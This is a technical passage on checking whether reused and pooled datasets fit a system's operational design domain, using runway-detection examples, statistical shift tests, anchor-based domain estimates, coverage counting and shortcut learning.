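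The real frames have a time to landing instead of a distance. Cappi and colleagues treat this time as a proxy for distance, since aircraft land at comparable speeds, and use it to compare the overall spread of real and synthetic images. The proxy works for that comparison but may not be enough to determine whether a single frame is inside the ODD. A frame taken 80 seconds before landing is 2.7 nautical miles out at a ground speed of 120 knots, which is inside the 3-mile limit, but 3.3 miles out at 150 knots, which is outside. Frames taken closer to landing are easier to check. If the team knows that the speed was between 100 and 160 knots, a frame taken 30 seconds before landing must be between 0.8 and 1.3 miles out, so it meets the distance condition.

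### Whether synthetic images are suitable

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained runway detectors with synthetic images and tested them on real photographs. They used images taken from an aircraft at 27 airports in the United States and generated others with the flight simulator X-Plane 12. None of the real training images showed a runway at night. They scored each detector by average precision, out of 100, on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports that were not in any training set.

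| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, daytime | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training with the simulated night images nearly tripled the night score, but the detector still performed much worse at night than by day. The researchers could find this out only because they had real night images for testing. The daytime result may also overstate the simulator's value, because the detector began from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. Chigot and colleagues suggest that this pretraining is why training on synthetic images alone worked so well.

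Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions in five simulators and trained a detector on each simulator's images. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those images and poorly on the rest. Since the positions were the same, the six ODD parameters cannot account for much of the difference, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to X-Plane's runway models and textures. The result does not contradict Chigot and colleagues, because the detectors were tested on other renderings rather than photographs. It does show that a detector trained on images within all six ranges can still do poorly on images from other sources because of how the training images look.

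Scores that measure how alike two image collections look are a poor substitute for such tests. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) reports that two popular scores correlate poorly with performance on the task. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *PASS* that a good overall score does not show that the synthetic images cover the variation in real ones.

A dataset's suitability also depends on the function it is used for. Zhu and colleagues find that both versions of LARD can support runway detection but not navigation that combines cameras with motion sensors, because the datasets contain separate images rather than continuous, synchronised recordings.

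*Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) notes that conventional simulators reproduce only the variations that someone has modelled, so generating more images will not add tyre marks or a dirty lens if nobody modelled them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore ask developers to identify the gaps between a simulation and the real world, show that these gaps do not matter for safety, and record the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection.

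### Checking ten invented records

In this invented example, an airline offers a team ten frames from its landing videos, filmed with the same camera and mounting as the team's own. The team checks them against the first version's ODD, including the restriction to clear daylight. It accepts a frame if it knows every condition holds, rejects it if it knows at least one fails, and otherwise marks it unknown. Any value not mentioned in the table is known and inside the ODD.

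| Frame | Metadata | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 nautical miles from the aiming point | Accept |
| 2 | 3.3 nautical miles | Reject: too far |
| 3 | 0.9 nautical miles, yaw 12° in a crosswind | Reject: yaw |
| 4 | Distance missing, light rain | Reject: weather |
| 5 | Distance and speed missing, 80 seconds to landing | Unknown |
| 6 | Pitch given as 4°, with no statement of whether this is up or down | Unknown |
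| 7 | Weather missing | Unknown |
| 8 | 2 nautical miles, with a parallel runway 200 metres to one side | Reject: two runways |
| 9 | The same landing as frame 8, at 1 nautical mile | Accept |
| 10 | Distance estimated as 2.95 nautical miles, give or take 0.2 | Unknown |

Rain already excludes frame 4, so the team does not need to find its missing distance. Frames 8 and 9 show why the team has to check individual frames rather than whole videos. If the aircraft is on the centreline of its intended runway and the two runways start level with each other, its lateral angle to the other runway is 3.1° at 2 nautical miles. This is within the 4° limit, so the aircraft is in both approach cones. At 1 nautical mile the angle is 6.2°, so the aircraft is only in the intended runway's cone.

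The outcomes also depend on the version of the ODD. The second version allows longer distances, larger yaw angles and several runways, so frames 2, 3 and 8 would meet the conditions they failed here. The team should store the ODD version with each outcome and recheck the rejected frames when the ODD changes.

Tracing in the other direction, from the ODD to the records, shows that the two accepted frames, from 1 and 1.2 nautical miles, leave the rest of the approach without usable data. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes doing this tracing systematically by dividing the ODD into scenarios and linking each one to the records that show it. The team then collects more records for scenarios that have too few, and can remove records that no scenario needs. Rabe expects this to shrink datasets without reducing performance but has not yet tested it on public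 driving datasets.

### What to ask about a source

Some questions apply to a whole data source, and the answers can rule it out before anyone checks individual records. An obvious one is where the data come from. Hawkins and colleagues consider using data from hospitals in the United States for a system that will predict patients' outcomes in Britain. They want the developers to state how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how those differences affect the data's validity.

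The next thing to check is which sensor the source used and where it was mounted. For an object detector on a road vehicle, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring that every image come from a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle, which would exclude aerial views. Ducoffe and colleagues regard satellite pictures of runways as incompatible with a forward-facing camera, even though both show runways. Smaller differences in mounting can also matter. Many of LARD's real frames come from cameras inside the cockpit, which is probably why the runway tends to appear towards the bottom right of the image.

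Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, extend the question to the whole acquisition chain, including the hardware, its settings and the recording conditions. The chain should be as close as possible to the one in service. Developers should identify any differences, estimate their effects, and validate the finished system on data from the actual chain. Some differences are easy to remove. For example, a team can reduce a sharp image to the resolution of its own camera, but it cannot restore detail that a lower-resolution camera never captured.

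The team should also ask how the data was processed after recording. Google does not disclose how Earth Studio combines and adapts its satellite images, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this processing could introduce biases. The *Dataset Definition Standard* recommends keeping the original files from each source separately, so that a team can trace each record to its source and repeat any conversion.

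For checking labels, the useful document is the instructions the annotators followed. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. They suggest telling annotators to use the part of the person closest to the road as the position. How annotators settle disagreements can also matter. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced a majority vote among three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on together.

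Selection is harder to reconstruct because the discarded records are usually gone. The second version of LARD started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. The plan implied roughly 147,000 images, and the *LARD 2.0* slides (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025) report 115,259 after cleaning. Most of the reasons for discarding images were rendering faults, such as a camera position inside a hillside. But the cleaning also removed runways with heavily degraded markings, and some of those markings may really have been worn. A team whose aircraft will use small airports should not assume that these images cover them.

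The last check is for duplicates. LARD's first training set has about 450 images per runway, so its 14,433 images are much less varied than one would expect from a set of that size. The *Dataset Definition Standard* warns against putting consecutive frames of a video into both training and test sets. LARD's first version also deliberately includes five runways in both sets, as synthetic images for training and real frames for testing, to measure the effect of moving from synthetic to real images. A team that wants to test on new runways has to remove these five.

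### When the metadata is missing

A team can sometimes recover a missing value from another record. For frame 7 in the invented batch, an archived weather report for the airport might be enough if the team knows when the video was made. The *Dataset Definition Standard* lists meteorological data as a source for fog, rain and snow, and astronomical tables as a source for the sun's position. For frame 5, the flight's recorded track could supply the speed or the distance itself.

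If nothing can settle whether a frame is inside the ODD, it should stay marked as unknown. It must not count towards coverage or go into an in-domain test set, because both require knowing that the frame is inside the ODD. It may still be useful in training. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers who use existing data to write down why it transfers to the new setting and what they assume about its relevance. An assessor can then examine the assumption, which would be impossible if someone had filled in the missing value with a plausible number.

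### How the check can fail

Estimated values are a common cause of failure. A team could estimate the missing distance from the runway's width in the image. With the 60° camera and a 45-metre runway, a width of 7 pixels means a distance of about 5,700 metres and 6 pixels means about 6,650, so an error of one pixel can move a frame across the 6,000-metre limit. The team has to include this uncertainty in the check, as with frame 10.

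Using estimated values as evidence of coverage can also be circular. Hawkins and colleagues describe filling in missing blood pressures from patients' ages, with a stated rationale, so that a model can use the records. This may be reasonable for training, but the filled-in values cannot show that the dataset includes patients whose blood pressure is unusual for their age, because the method never produces unusual values.

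Labels may be estimates too. Chigot and colleagues' real images have boxes computed from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and they acknowledge that poor calibration or cloud can make the boxes wrong, as when a box marks a runway hidden behind a cloud. The images of the eight test airports come from the same collection, so some of the lost points in the results may reflect errors in the labels rather than in the detector.

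Unit errors that pass a range check can also make coverage look better than it is. If a team reads a reused dataset's distances in kilometres as nautical miles, and the data stops at 3 kilometres, it will appear to cover the whole approach, although it covers only the nearest 1.6 nautical miles.

A team can misread angles in the same way, and LARD's documents contain an example. Bougacha and colleagues give the second version's pitch range as −15° to 5°, with negative values for nose down, while the slides by Pagetti and colleagues give −5° to 15°. The most likely explanation is that the sign is reversed. A frame with the nose 10° up would then fail the paper's range but pass the slides'. Any frame between −5° and 5° would pass both, so a test on a few ordinary frames would not expose the mistake.

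An example file in the paper lists the pitch as 86.1. This makes sense if the tool measures pitch from straight down, so that 90° is level and the camera points 3.9° below the horizon. Overlooking this convention is less dangerous, because the check would reject every frame and somebody would notice.

Finally, label definitions can differ at the edge of the ODD, as they do between the driving datasets. LARD's second version labels a runway "Extended ODD" if at least one parameter is outside its normal range but within twice the limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with the same settings, one with only the runways inside the ODD as targets and the other with the extended ones as well.

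| Training targets | Score, counting runways inside the ODD | Score, counting extended runways too |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 69.7 | 65.0 |
| Inside and extended | 62.7 | 69.4 |

Each detector outscores the other under the labelling rule it was trained with. The second detector scores lower in the first column largely because it finds extended runways, which the stricter rule counts as false alarms. If a team merged datasets labelled under different rules, the model would learn to find borderline runways in some images and ignore them in others, so the team has to choose one rule and relabel the other dataset before training.

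## Testing statistically whether reused data match the domain

A reused dataset can pass every check on its declared parameters and still be wrong for the domain. Nearly all of its frames may come from the last mile of the approach. A unit error may have changed every distance without moving any out of range. The images may also differ from the team's own in an undeclared property, such as file compression. These problems show up as patterns across many records, so a team needs statistics to find them.

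Every statistical test of whether reused data match the domain compares the data with a reference. If the ODD specifies a distribution for a parameter, the team can test against that distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of all suitable camera images, so for images the team needs a reference sample. The sample should contain records known to be inside the ODD and taken with the sensor the system will use. If it contains no dusk images, dusk images in the reused data will register as a mismatch even when they are suitable.

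A team should not use its in-domain test set as the reference sample, even if it has little data. If it selects training data for their resemblance to the test set, the test score will no longer be an independent measure of performance.

A poorly chosen reference can also create or exaggerate a mismatch. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. It examines 75,836 recordings of air-traffic speech. Women speak in 25% of them but make up only 4.9% of the world's pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. By role, women speak in 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, compared with about 5% of pilots worldwide, and in 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, compared with a reference figure of 20%. Weighting the reference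 figures for the two roles by the dataset's mix of pilots and controllers gives an expected share of about 12%, so the comparison with 4.9% exaggerates the mismatch. The remaining mismatch comes almost entirely from the controllers. The project found no reference figures for accents, so it could not compare them meaningfully.

### One parameter at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a single parameter in two samples. For each value *z*, it takes the proportion of records at or below *z* in the reference sample, *F*(*z*), and in the reused data, *G*(*z*). The result is the largest gap between the two proportions:

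*D* = max |*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)|

Suppose that 40% of a drone team's reference images were taken below 10 metres, compared with 60% of a reused set, and that the gap is no larger at any other altitude. *D* is then 0.2. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if two samples from the same distribution would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. With *n* independent records in each sample, *D* must exceed about 1.36√(2/*n*) to be significant.

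| Records in each sample | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.086 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 |

The gap of 0.2 is not significant with 50 records in each sample, although it could reflect a large difference. With 5,000 records in each, even a difference between 40% and 43% is significant, but it may not affect the detector's performance. A team could therefore avoid detecting a mismatch by testing fewer records.

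It is more useful to estimate how large the true gap between two datasets could be than to test whether they are identical. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a test for whether two datasets are close enough. For a single parameter, a standard 95% confidence bound serves the same purpose. If the observed gap *D* is 0.2 with 50 records in each sample, the true gap could be as large as 0.62, but if *D* is 0.03 with 5,000 records in each, the bound is about 0.07. The team can compare the bound with a tolerance it chose in advance. A small sample raises the bound and so makes the data harder to accept, whereas it makes a test for identical distributions easier to pass.

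These tests work only if the records are independent. Frames from the same landing resemble one another, so 5,000 frames from ten landings are much closer to ten independent records than to 5,000.

Testing several parameters also makes a false alarm more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the six parameters is tested at the 0.83% level.

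### Several parameters, or a whole image

Testing each parameter separately can miss differences in how parameters combine. In LARD's second version, the ODD allows a yaw of 20° more than 2,500 metres from the threshold but not closer. Suppose a reference sample and a reused set each have half their frames far from the runway, half near it, and a yaw of 20° in half. If the frames with the large yaw are the far ones in the reference sample but the near ones in the reused set, distance and yaw would each have the same distribution in both sets, yet half of the reused frames would be outside the ODD. The check on individual records would catch these frames because the ODD states the rule, but it cannot detect a breach of a relation that nobody has written down.

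A kernel two-sample test compares all the parameters together. It uses a function *k* that equals 1 for two identical records and approaches 0 as records get further apart. With *x* for reference records and *y* for reused ones, the statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the two sets have the same distribution, records from different sets are as similar on average as records from the same set, and the result is close to zero. To check whether the result is unusually large, the team shuffles the records between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. The difference is significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the original.

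Images have so many pixels that these tests lose much of their power, so researchers first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) compared ways of doing this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added noise to some images, rotated or shifted others, and removed images of one class, then recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

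| New images tested | Outputs of a trained label classifier, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | Features from an untrained network, kernel test | Classifier trained to separate the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not run | 67% |

The best method overall used a classifier already trained for the original task. The classifier output a probability for each of the ten classes, and testing each probability separately worked at least as well as testing them all jointly. With 10,000 images, the method missed about a fifth of the changes and detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. This matters for pooling because a reused collection may contain a small unsuitable part.

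*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) closely reproduced most of these measurements and also separated the results by dataset. With 1,000 images, all three of the tests it ran detected every combined change to images and labels on MNIST, but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10. A detection rate from a published benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a team's own camera images. The team can measure its own rate by mixing a known proportion of unsuitable images into part of its reference data and counting how often the test detects them.

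### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A team can also train a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the reference sample or the reused data. The team trains it on half of each dataset and measures its accuracy on the other half. With equal numbers from both sources, a classifier that has learned nothing useful will score about 50%.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a classifier's accuracy at telling two datasets apart to estimate how different they are. An accuracy of *A* corresponds to a difference of 2*A* − 1, so 60% accuracy gives 0.2. This means the classifier has found a group of conditions that contains 20 percentage points more of the reused data than of the reference data. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

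The strength of the evidence from an accuracy figure depends on the number of held-out records. With 50 records, 60% accuracy is weak evidence, because guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% about one time in five. With 500, guessing would almost never reach 60%. With 20,000, even 51% is statistically significant, but it corresponds to a difference of only 0.02.

An accuracy close to 50% shows only that this classifier, with this amount of training data, found little difference. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the approach did badly with 100 images or fewer, partly because it has to use half of them for training. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) compares newer methods of this kind with methods that use every record for the test. It reports that one of the methods it proposes outperformed other sample-splitting tests on a standard particle-physics dataset. A better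 test would help a team with few reference records, but this result does not show how well the method works on camera images.

If the classifier's accuracy is high, the team needs to find out why before acting on it. The networks that identified the source of Liu and He's web images, for example, relied partly on the images' original resolution. If one source supplies JPEG files and another supplies uncompressed images, a classifier may separate them almost perfectly without using anything about the runway. The team can convert both sets to the same format, train the classifier again and see how much accuracy remains. It can also look at the reused images that the classifier identifies most confidently, which often show how the two sets differ.

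Two setup mistakes can make a classifier accurate even when the reused data match the reference sample. If the reused set is ten times as large as the reference sample, a classifier that labels everything "reused" is right 91% of the time. If frames from the same landing are in both the training and held-out halves, the classifier can recognise the landing without learning anything general about the source. The team should use equal numbers of reused and reference frames and put all frames from a landing in the same half.

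### Scoring individual records

Density and one-class methods learn only from the reference sample and then score each reused record separately. Kernel density estimation measures how densely the reference records lie around a point. A Gaussian mixture model describes the sample as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to the closest reference records. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the sample, and an isolation forest measures how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the others.

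These methods can detect an unusual combination of values even if each value is in range. They miss errors that turn an unusual record into an ordinary one, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000. They also cannot distinguish a rare valid condition from an invalid one if both are far from the reference records. A small reference sample makes this worse because it has no records from large parts of the real domain.

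Out-of-distribution detectors address the same problem with a trained neural network. An early, simple version flags an image if the network gives no label a high probability. Others compare the internal features the network computes for the image with those it computes for its training images. These detectors can work on images without metadata, but their results depend on what the network has learned as well as on the image.

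Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it because few training images showed it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings the developers chose. An out-of-distribution detector could flag all three signs, although only the Chinese one is outside the ODD, and discarding images of the rare European sign would leave even fewer to train on. Conversely, if a reused network was trained on many aerial photographs, the detector may not flag an image taken from 50 metres, although the drone's ODD ends at 20.

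Methods that score individual records can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a team has 10,000 reused records, of which 100 are outside the ODD. Its detector finds 90 of these but also flags 5% of the 9,900 valid records, or 495. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged records are outside the ODD, so the team has to examine them before discarding any. Collecting more reused data would not improve this percentage.

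### Building a domain from recorded conditions

Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a detector that needs training creates a second assurance problem and would need its own ODD. Their method applies a fixed formula to parameters, such as altitude and speed, instead of images. It treats recorded conditions known to be inside the domain as anchor points and calculates how close any other condition is to them.

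The developers start by setting aside some of the inside records for calibration. They then merge records that are closer together than the recording equipment can distinguish, and keep one anchor for each group. For anchor *i*, the local affinity at a condition *x* is:

*a*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)² / *σ*ᵢₖ²)

The sum runs over the parameters *k*, and *σ*ᵢₖ is the anchor's width along each one. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines all *N* anchors:

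*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *a*ᵢ(*x*))

The product is small if any anchor is close or if many are moderately close. The total therefore rises as evidence accumulates but never exceeds 1.

The data determine the widths. Let *m* be the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, and *d*ᵢₖ the distance from anchor *i* to its nearest neighbour along parameter *k*. With the default settings:

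*σ*ᵢₖ² = (*κ* − *λ*) exp(−*d*ᵢₖ/*m*) + *λ*, where *κ* = *m*² ln *N* and *λ* = *κ*e⁻¹⁰

Anchors with close neighbours get the largest widths, to cover the gaps between records. An isolated anchor gets a small width, so a single unusual record cannot add a large region to the domain.

An invented example with one parameter shows the arithmetic. There are two anchors, at 0 and 1, and both have a width of 0.5. (The rule gives 0.505.)

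| Condition | Affinity from the anchor at 0 | Affinity from the anchor at 1 | Combined affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 − 0.393 × 0.393 = 0.85 |
| *x* = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 1 − 0.9997 × 0.865 = 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the condition halfway between the anchors is inside the domain and *x* = 2 is outside. The example also shows why the method removes duplicates. If the record at 1 appeared ten times and the widths stayed the same, the combined affinity at 2 would rise from 0.14 to 0.77, which would put *x* = 2 inside the domain although nobody had recorded a new condition.

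### Known outside points and the threshold

Developers may also have records they know are outside the domain. The affinity at each of these must not exceed a limit *ξ*. If any does, the method takes the record with the highest affinity, finds the anchor that contributes most to it, and reduces that anchor's squared width by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every outside record meets the limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

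In the invented example, suppose that *x* = 1.5 is known to be outside the domain and that *ξ* is 0.1. The affinity of *x* = 1.5 starts at 0.61. Halving the squared width of the anchor at 1 three times reduces it to 0.03, which is below *ξ*. The correction also lowers the affinity at 0.5 from 0.85 to 0.61, so excluding one condition weakens the evidence that nearby conditions are inside. The method gives no guarantee about unsafe conditions that are missing from the outside records.

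To set the threshold, the developers choose the largest proportion of valid records they are willing to exclude, then calculate the affinity of each calibration record and sort the results. With 99 calibration records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 records, and with 99 the threshold is the lowest affinity. The guarantee holds if future inside records come from the same source in the same proportions as the calibration records, which is usually not the case with reused data.

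### Benchmark and aviation results

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with several others on invented domains whose boundaries they knew. Each method learned from 1,000 points inside the domain and then ranked 100,000 new points. A score of 1 means the method ranked every new point inside the domain above every one outside it.

| Method | Two separate discs | Banana-shaped region | Five-parameter domain |
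|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Isolation forest | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| Convex hull | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The anchor method is competitive but not the most accurate. Its main advantages for an assessor are that the order of the records doesn't affect the result and that developers can trace the result to individual anchors. Every method except the hull and the support vector machine did worse with five parameters than on either two-parameter shape, and the landing ODD has six parameters.

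Calibrating the threshold also matters. On a five-parameter domain with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the anchor method accepted 86% of points outside the domain, because many weak affinities added up. In separate tests with calibrated thresholds on three domains, including this one, it excluded between 94% and almost 100% of outside points, and the proportion of valid points it excluded stayed close to the budget.

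In a simple two-parameter domain, the average ranking score also rose with the number of anchors, from 0.734 with 5 anchors to 0.949 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

For the aviation test, the researchers used 622,110 recorded states from a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, and 385,925 from one that avoids them by turning. They tested each resulting domain on a million points. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. However, the known ODDs were easy to stay within because they were plain ranges without relations between parameters.

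The dangerous region that the researchers removed from the vertical data was a harder test. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the points in that region, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied records from the region as known outside points.

With a 10% exclusion budget, the method rejected 41% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. The budget applied to states like those in the recordings, but many test points were in valid conditions that the recordings did not cover. This is a serious limitation for reuse, because teams often borrow data to fill those gaps. A reused record that meets every declared condition but has a low affinity may be one of the most valuable in the set, so the team should have an expert review it instead of rejecting it automatically.

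The method also accepts whatever the anchors contain, including unsafe conditions that someone recorded as valid by mistake. The horizontal system uses headings from −180° to 180°, and the formula wrongly treats −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. A team with similar parameters would have to correct this before relying on the scores.

### Counting coverage

These scores do not directly show which parts of the ODD lack data, but a team can find those parts by dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting the records in each combination of bins. Six parameters with five bins each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. LARD's first training set has 14,433 images, so it could not fill every combination even if each image fell in a different one.

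A more practical target is to cover every pair of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 cells, for 375 cells in total. Each record fills one cell for every pair, so 25 carefully chosen records could in principle fill all 375, but they would cover only 0.16% of the full combinations. Pairwise coverage can reveal gaps, but it cannot show that the data cover interactions among three or more parameters.

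Some cells should be empty. LARD's second version allows a roll of 25° only beyond 4,500 metres, so no valid record should combine that roll with a distance of 1,000 metres. The team has to mark these cells before counting. It should also decide how many independent sources each cell needs, because hundreds of frames can fill many cells and still all show the same runway.

Counting the filled cells shows how much pooling extends coverage of the six parameters. A reused set that adds 10,000 images but fills no new cells does not extend it, though it may still add new runways or lighting conditions. A much smaller set could fill most of the empty cells.

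Adding examples to rare cells also changes the distribution of the data. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between representativeness and coverage, because developers have to include more examples of rare cases than occur in service for the model to learn them. They recommend analysing the ODD to decide how far to over-represent these cases. Most of the methods they tested do not address completeness or representativeness directly. None could isolate the factors that influence these properties, such as the model's architecture or the labelling process, and all needed expert interpretation. The EASA report advises combining several methods, some before training and some after.

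### Misleading matches and harmless mismatches

A statistical match cannot replace the check on individual records, because two datasets can match closely even if one contains records from outside the ODD. Suppose 50 images in a reused set of 5,000 come from an altitude of 50 metres, and the rest have the same distribution as the reference sample. The 50 images can change the cumulative proportions by at most 0.01. With 5,000 records in each sample, the smallest significant gap is 0.027, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will usually miss them, but an altitude limit would catch all 50.

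Comparing images also cannot detect differences in labelling rules, so the team has to compare the labels too, ideally by relabelling a sample of the reused images under its own rules.

A mismatch, however, may do no harm. MNIST has separate training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as coming from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In another experiment, the training images showed objects from one range of angles and the test images from the opposite range. The statistical tests detected this easily, but the classifier again performed as well as before.

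Whether a mismatch matters depends on the model and its task, so the team has to look at errors as well as inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes testing for differences associated with higher error in particular subgroups, which a general comparison of inputs may not reveal. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a simpler check that also works when the new data arrive without labels. The team selects the records that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, has someone label them, and measures the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the records gave a good estimate.

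## Measuring what pooled data does to the model

Checking the data alone can't show whether pooling will harm a model, because mismatched datasets may do no harm and a pool that passes every check may still make the model worse. A team has to train one model with the added data and one without, then compare them. The choice of test set matters a great deal, because a model can score well on a pooled test set without having learned its task.

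### A model that recognises only the source

In an invented example, a team pools 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals to train a model to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia is present in 30% of hospital A's images and 1% of hospital B's. The trained model identifies the hospital from a marker in the corner of the image, then labels every image from A as pneumonia and every image from B as clear, using no information from the lungs.

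| Source and model's label | Images with pneumonia | Images without |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, all labelled pneumonia | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Hospital B, all labelled clear | 100 | 9,900 |

The model finds 3,000 of the 3,100 cases, a sensitivity of 96.8%. It correctly clears 9,900 of the 16,900 other images, a specificity of 58.6%. Medical studies often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. This model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, or 0.78. But within either hospital, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

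A feature like the marker is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold in use. Source identity can be a shortcut only if the label is more common in one source than in another. A team can therefore use the label counts in each source to calculate, before training, the AUC a model would reach by recognising the source alone.

A runway detector can learn a shortcut in the same way. Suppose a team tries to reduce false alarms by adding motorway images from another camera, none of which contains a runway. The detector may learn to report no runway in any image from that camera, and still mistake motorways for runways in images from the aircraft's camera.

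### What training on a mixture minimises

Training looks for the model *h* with the lowest average error on the pool. If source *j* supplies *n*ⱼ of the *n* records, and *R*ⱼ(*h*) is the model's error rate on that source, the average is called the mixture risk:

*R*(*h*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *R*ⱼ(*h*), where *w*ⱼ = *n*ⱼ/*n*

The error inside the ODD may be only a small part of this sum. Suppose a drone team has 1,000 images of its own and borrows 9,000 taken at other altitudes, and training could produce either of two models.

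| | Error on own images | Error on borrowed images | Mixture risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Second model | 8% | 10% | 9.8% |

Training will favour the second model, although the first is better inside the ODD. The first would have the lower mixture risk only if the team's own images made up more than about 87% of the pool. A larger network might do well on both sets, but any network has limited capacity, and some of that capacity may be used for conditions the drone will never meet.

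Merging also changes how common each class is. In the invented hospital pool, 15.5% of images show pneumonia, which matches neither hospital's rate. Suppose an image has a faint shadow that is four times as common with pneumonia as without. The chance that the patient has pneumonia is 63% at hospital A and 4% at hospital B. A model trained on the pool would estimate 42% for both if it could not recognise the hospital. Recognising the hospital improves predictions on the pool, so training rewards it.

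Merging two collections can also put copies of test images into the training set, because both may contain frames from the same public video. If a detector finds 80% of runways in new images and all of them in images it was trained on, and 200 of the 1,000 test images are copies, it will score 84%, and the added source will appear to have helped. Comparing files finds only exact copies, so the team also has to compare the images themselves to find copies that were resized or recompressed.

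### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model trained on a source *S* can do in a target domain *T*, which here is the ODD:

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + *λ*

The model's error in the domain, *ε*ₜ, is at most *ε*ₛ + ½*d* + *λ*, where *ε*ₛ is its error on the source. The term ½*d* measures how different the inputs are. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of models of the kind being trained, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree in the domain. The term *λ* is the lowest total error, source plus domain, that any one model of that kind can reach.

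Conflicting label rules increase *λ*. If a tenth of the images in each dataset are borderline cases, and the two datasets give identical borderline images opposite labels, every model will be wrong about each of those images in one dataset or the other. *λ* is then at least 0.1, however much data the team adds.

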